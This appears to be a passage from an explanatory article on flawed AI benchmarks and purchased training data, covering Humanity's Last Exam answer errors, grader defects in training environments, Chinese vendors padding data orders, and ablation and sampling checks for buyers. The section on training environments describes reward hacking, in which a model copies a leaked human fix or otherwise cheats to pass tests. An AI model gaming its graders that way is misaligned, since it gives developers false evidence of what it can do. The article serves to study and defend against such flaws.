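FutureHouse blames the incentives. A writer who needs a question that models get wrong can find a deep problem or write something tricky, and the tricky question usually takes less work. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists had made a few very short-lived atoms. In the online comment *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus gives the question as an example of writers looking for "gotchas". Chemists also expect oganesson to be a solid at room temperature, so the answer may not be a gas.

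Keeping only the questions that models get wrong would produce a faulty test even if the writers had no wish to trick anyone. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 5% of which have a wrong answer in the key. Models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions, and the organisers discard those, leaving 190. All 50 faulty questions remain, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. The share of faulty questions has risen from 5% to 21%. This share grows as models improve, and would be 34% if they could answer 90% of the sound questions.

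The 29% figure needs caution because published papers can be wrong and some questions have no settled answer. The organisers later checked a health-focused subset and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% under a stricter count. Neither estimate covers the exam's many mathematics questions, where the literature matters less. But even 18% is a high error rate for a test meant to separate the best models. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

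### Defects in training environments

Both benchmarks resemble the training data developers now buy, in which each task comes with a grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at developers and vendors for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a very complicated programming task could occasionally reach $20,000. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put an accurate copy of a product as complex as Slack at about $300,000. As Barber and Denain explain, one replica may support hundreds of tasks, so a single fault in it can spoil all of them.

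The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task intended. For example, a programming environment may accidentally include the project's later history, which contains the human-written fix. The model can then copy the fix and pass every test. Vendors often have to revise a grader many times before it resists reward hacking.

One researcher complained that "everyone" uses AI to throw together website clones so full of bugs that they are useless for training. Another didn't know how to make sure contractors weren't using chatbots to do the work. Several people said managing quality was the hard part of growing, and one vendor said it was the only thing holding back its sales. Vendors can generate many tasks by computer program, but Erdil and colleagues, who sell handmade tasks, argue that these are less varied than handmade ones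 and give weaker feedback.

Some buyers try to catch impossible tasks by requiring the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. This rule also discards good tasks, because a model that can solve a sound task 2% of the time will fail all 64 attempts in about 27% of cases, and all 128 in about 8%. A buyer can avoid discarding these tasks by asking an expert who hasn't seen the answer to solve them, which the interviewees call a blind solve.

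Neither check exposes a bad grader. A model that cheats in 5% of its attempts will appear to have solved a difficult task, so somebody has to read the successful attempts as well as count them. The interviewees didn't say how common these faults were, or name models that had learned from faulty tasks. Some interviewees sell environments and would benefit if buyers worried more about quality, but people at the developers had similar concerns.

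### A 5-million-yuan order in China

The most extreme account of bad purchased data comes from the Chinese technology press. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (roughly, "The hidden world of large-model data", 2026) describes a leading Beijing developer's order for 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming. The developer paid 50 yuan per item. The main vendor passed the work to regional firms for 30 yuan, and they passed it to campus agents for 12 to 15. The students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan, or 3–6% of the developer's price.

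Buyers could typically check only 3–5% of a delivery, so the vendors prepared the first 5% carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest. The article relies on earlier reporting by the outlet Silicon Star and doesn't identify the developer, so outsiders can't confirm the story or find out whether any model was trained on the data.

If the story is accurate, the buyer's sample was large enough but badly chosen. A random sample of 3,000 items, or 3 per cent of the 100,000, would have contained about 2,850 filler items, and even ten items chosen at random would have exposed the filler. The trick works only if the buyer checks the beginning of the delivery, the vendor knows in advance which items the buyer will check, or the filler looks convincing. A buyer can rule out the first two at no cost by choosing the sample at random after delivery.

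Convincing filler is harder to deal with. Unnamed sources told Huxiu that some vendors have experts endorse machine-generated data. This saves the vendors money on labour. Huxiu's *Kimi实习生开公司，估值快200亿了* (2026), about a data company founded by former interns, puts experts' pay at 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour and says vendors pass 60–70% of their revenue to labelling contractors. At 600 yuan an hour, a vendor would pay an expert 600 yuan to spend an hour writing an answer, but only 20 yuan to spend two minutes approving a chatbot's answer.

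According to Huxiu, Jinyan Su, a researcher who works on the later stages of model training, thinks the sale of machine-made data is widespread. In her view, a few leading vendors really hire experts, but small start-ups sell machine-made data almost exclusively, with at most a quick check by a person, though she gives no count. Machine-made data isn't always worse, and developers produce plenty of it themselves, but a buyer that pays for a doctor's judgement and gets a chatbot's has overpaid and may teach its own model the chatbot's mistakes. A developer may also rewrite 100,000 purchased items to make 300,000, and any wrong answer would then appear three times.

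### Training with and without a vendor's data

By late 2026 Chinese developers were testing purchased data by its effect on a model. They trained one version with a vendor's data and another without it, then compared the two, a method called ablation. Huxiu reports that developers had begun to calculate the return on their spending and to blacklist vendors whose data turned out to be a mess. According to the later article, they tested vendors one by one and permanently removed the bad ones.

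An ablation measures what the buyer cares about most, but a small one can easily mislead. Suppose models trained with and without a vendor's data each get about half of a 500-question test right. Chance alone typically moves the difference between their scores by about 3 percentage points, so the buyer can't reliably detect a 2-point gain. A test with 5,000 questions would reduce the typical error to 1 point. The buyer also needs a separate run for each vendor, plus one with none of their data, so comparing five vendors takes six runs. At $20,000 each, the runs cost $120,000, which is 2.4% of a $5 million order but more than twice the value of a $50,000 one.

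Huxiu found that developers often judged data by eye or tried it on a very small model. The same batch could seem good at one company and bad at another. Both companies could be right, because careful accounting tasks may help a model that is weak at accounting and do nothing for one that is already good at it. A vendor can therefore lose a client through no fault of its own.

The results also depend on the test, which some vendors supply too. Su argues that a vendor has a reason to publish a benchmark on which models do badly, because developers may then buy its data to improve their scores. Critics describe benchmarks with ambiguous questions, unrelated tasks joined into one long task, and graders that reject valid answers. OpenAI found strict tests and vague instructions in the benchmarks it audited, though these flaws seem to have been accidental. Some vendors allegedly also sell practice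 material from the same source as their benchmark. If a developer trained a model on such material and tested it on that benchmark, the score would rise even if the model had learned nothing useful beyond the benchmark.

### Whether large buyers now correct the market

Large developers can punish a bad vendor in other ways besides blacklisting it. Chinese orders go through repeated acceptance checks, and Huxiu reports that buyers may reduce or cancel an order that falls short. Some developers have also changed who makes purchasing decisions. ByteDance has combined several purchasing and quality-checking teams, Tencent's chief scientist now also runs its data department, and Alibaba has given leading researchers more say over purchases. These changes should help where a purchasing manager would otherwise save money on labels and leave the training team to deal with the consequences.

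The threat of losing a client deters only vendors that expect several more orders. Huxiu reported that some founders admitted they had no particular technical advantage and were trying the business for six months while developers had money to spend. A ban after that wouldn't worry them. A developer that drops a vendor also has little reason to warn competing developers, so the vendor may sell to them instead.

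Developers also switch vendors for reasons other than quality. Sacra reports that Google had planned to spend about $200 million on Scale in 2025 before it pulled back over Meta's purchase. Meta later suspended its work with Mercor after a leak of four terabytes of data.

Personal connections can weaken the discipline further. People in the Chinese industry told Huxiu that contacts were a vendor's real advantage, because friends at a developer could tell it what the next order would be. Vendors have also allegedly promised shares to people who influenced purchases. Buying more data can make results worse if the labels contain systematic errors, but one purchasing manager reasoned that it could hardly do so and that the data budget was already approved.

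Large buyers probably correct quality failures in part of the market, mainly where they order repeatedly from established vendors and can measure the benefit. The evidence for this is weaker for new vendors and for work such as medical advice, where a grader may share the writer's mistake. Some developers are responding by buying less. One vendor told Barber and Denain that developers had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house, which avoids the vendor's margin and keeps the developers' plans secret.

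### What smaller buyers can do

A start-up can't afford six training runs to choose a vendor, but it can check whether the tasks make sense. Suppose it buys 200 tasks at $500 each and pays experts $150 per task to solve a random 20 of them blind. The check costs $3,000, or 3% of the order. If 30% of the tasks are broken, there is less than one chance in a thousand that all 20 will be sound. If 10% are broken, the chance is about 12%, so a clean result makes a 30% failure rate very unlikely but doesn't rule out a 10% rate. Experts may also fail a sound task because it is difficult, so the buyer needs to find out why they failed before rejecting it.

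With AI models, buyers can afford to search more of their data for flaws. OpenAI says flaws are easier to detect than they were even recently, because models can inspect instructions, tests and failed attempts. In its check of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers confirmed that 87% of the tasks flagged by an automated filter were broken. A small buyer could use a similar filter to choose which tasks its experts review. However, the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit didn't measure how many broken ones the filter missed. The buyer should therefore include some unflagged tasks in its sample. If a tenth of the unflagged tasks are broken, a random sample of 40 has about a 98% chance of including at least one broken task.

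Such a filter works less well on answers that a chatbot wrote, because the model checking them may make the same mistakes. To check those answers, the buyer needs an expert who works out the answer before seeing the vendor's version. Some problems can be fixed without an expert, for example by deleting a project's later history so that a model can't copy the repair from it.

Small buyers can also share the cost of good data. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell to others. At that ratio, a task that costs $2,000 with exclusive rights would cost $400 to $500 without them, and the buyer could spend some of the savings on checking it. The buyer's competitors may train on the same task, but they may also find faults that the buyer missed. The contract should therefore require the vendor to tell every customer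 about any fault that one of them reports, and to supply the corrected version.
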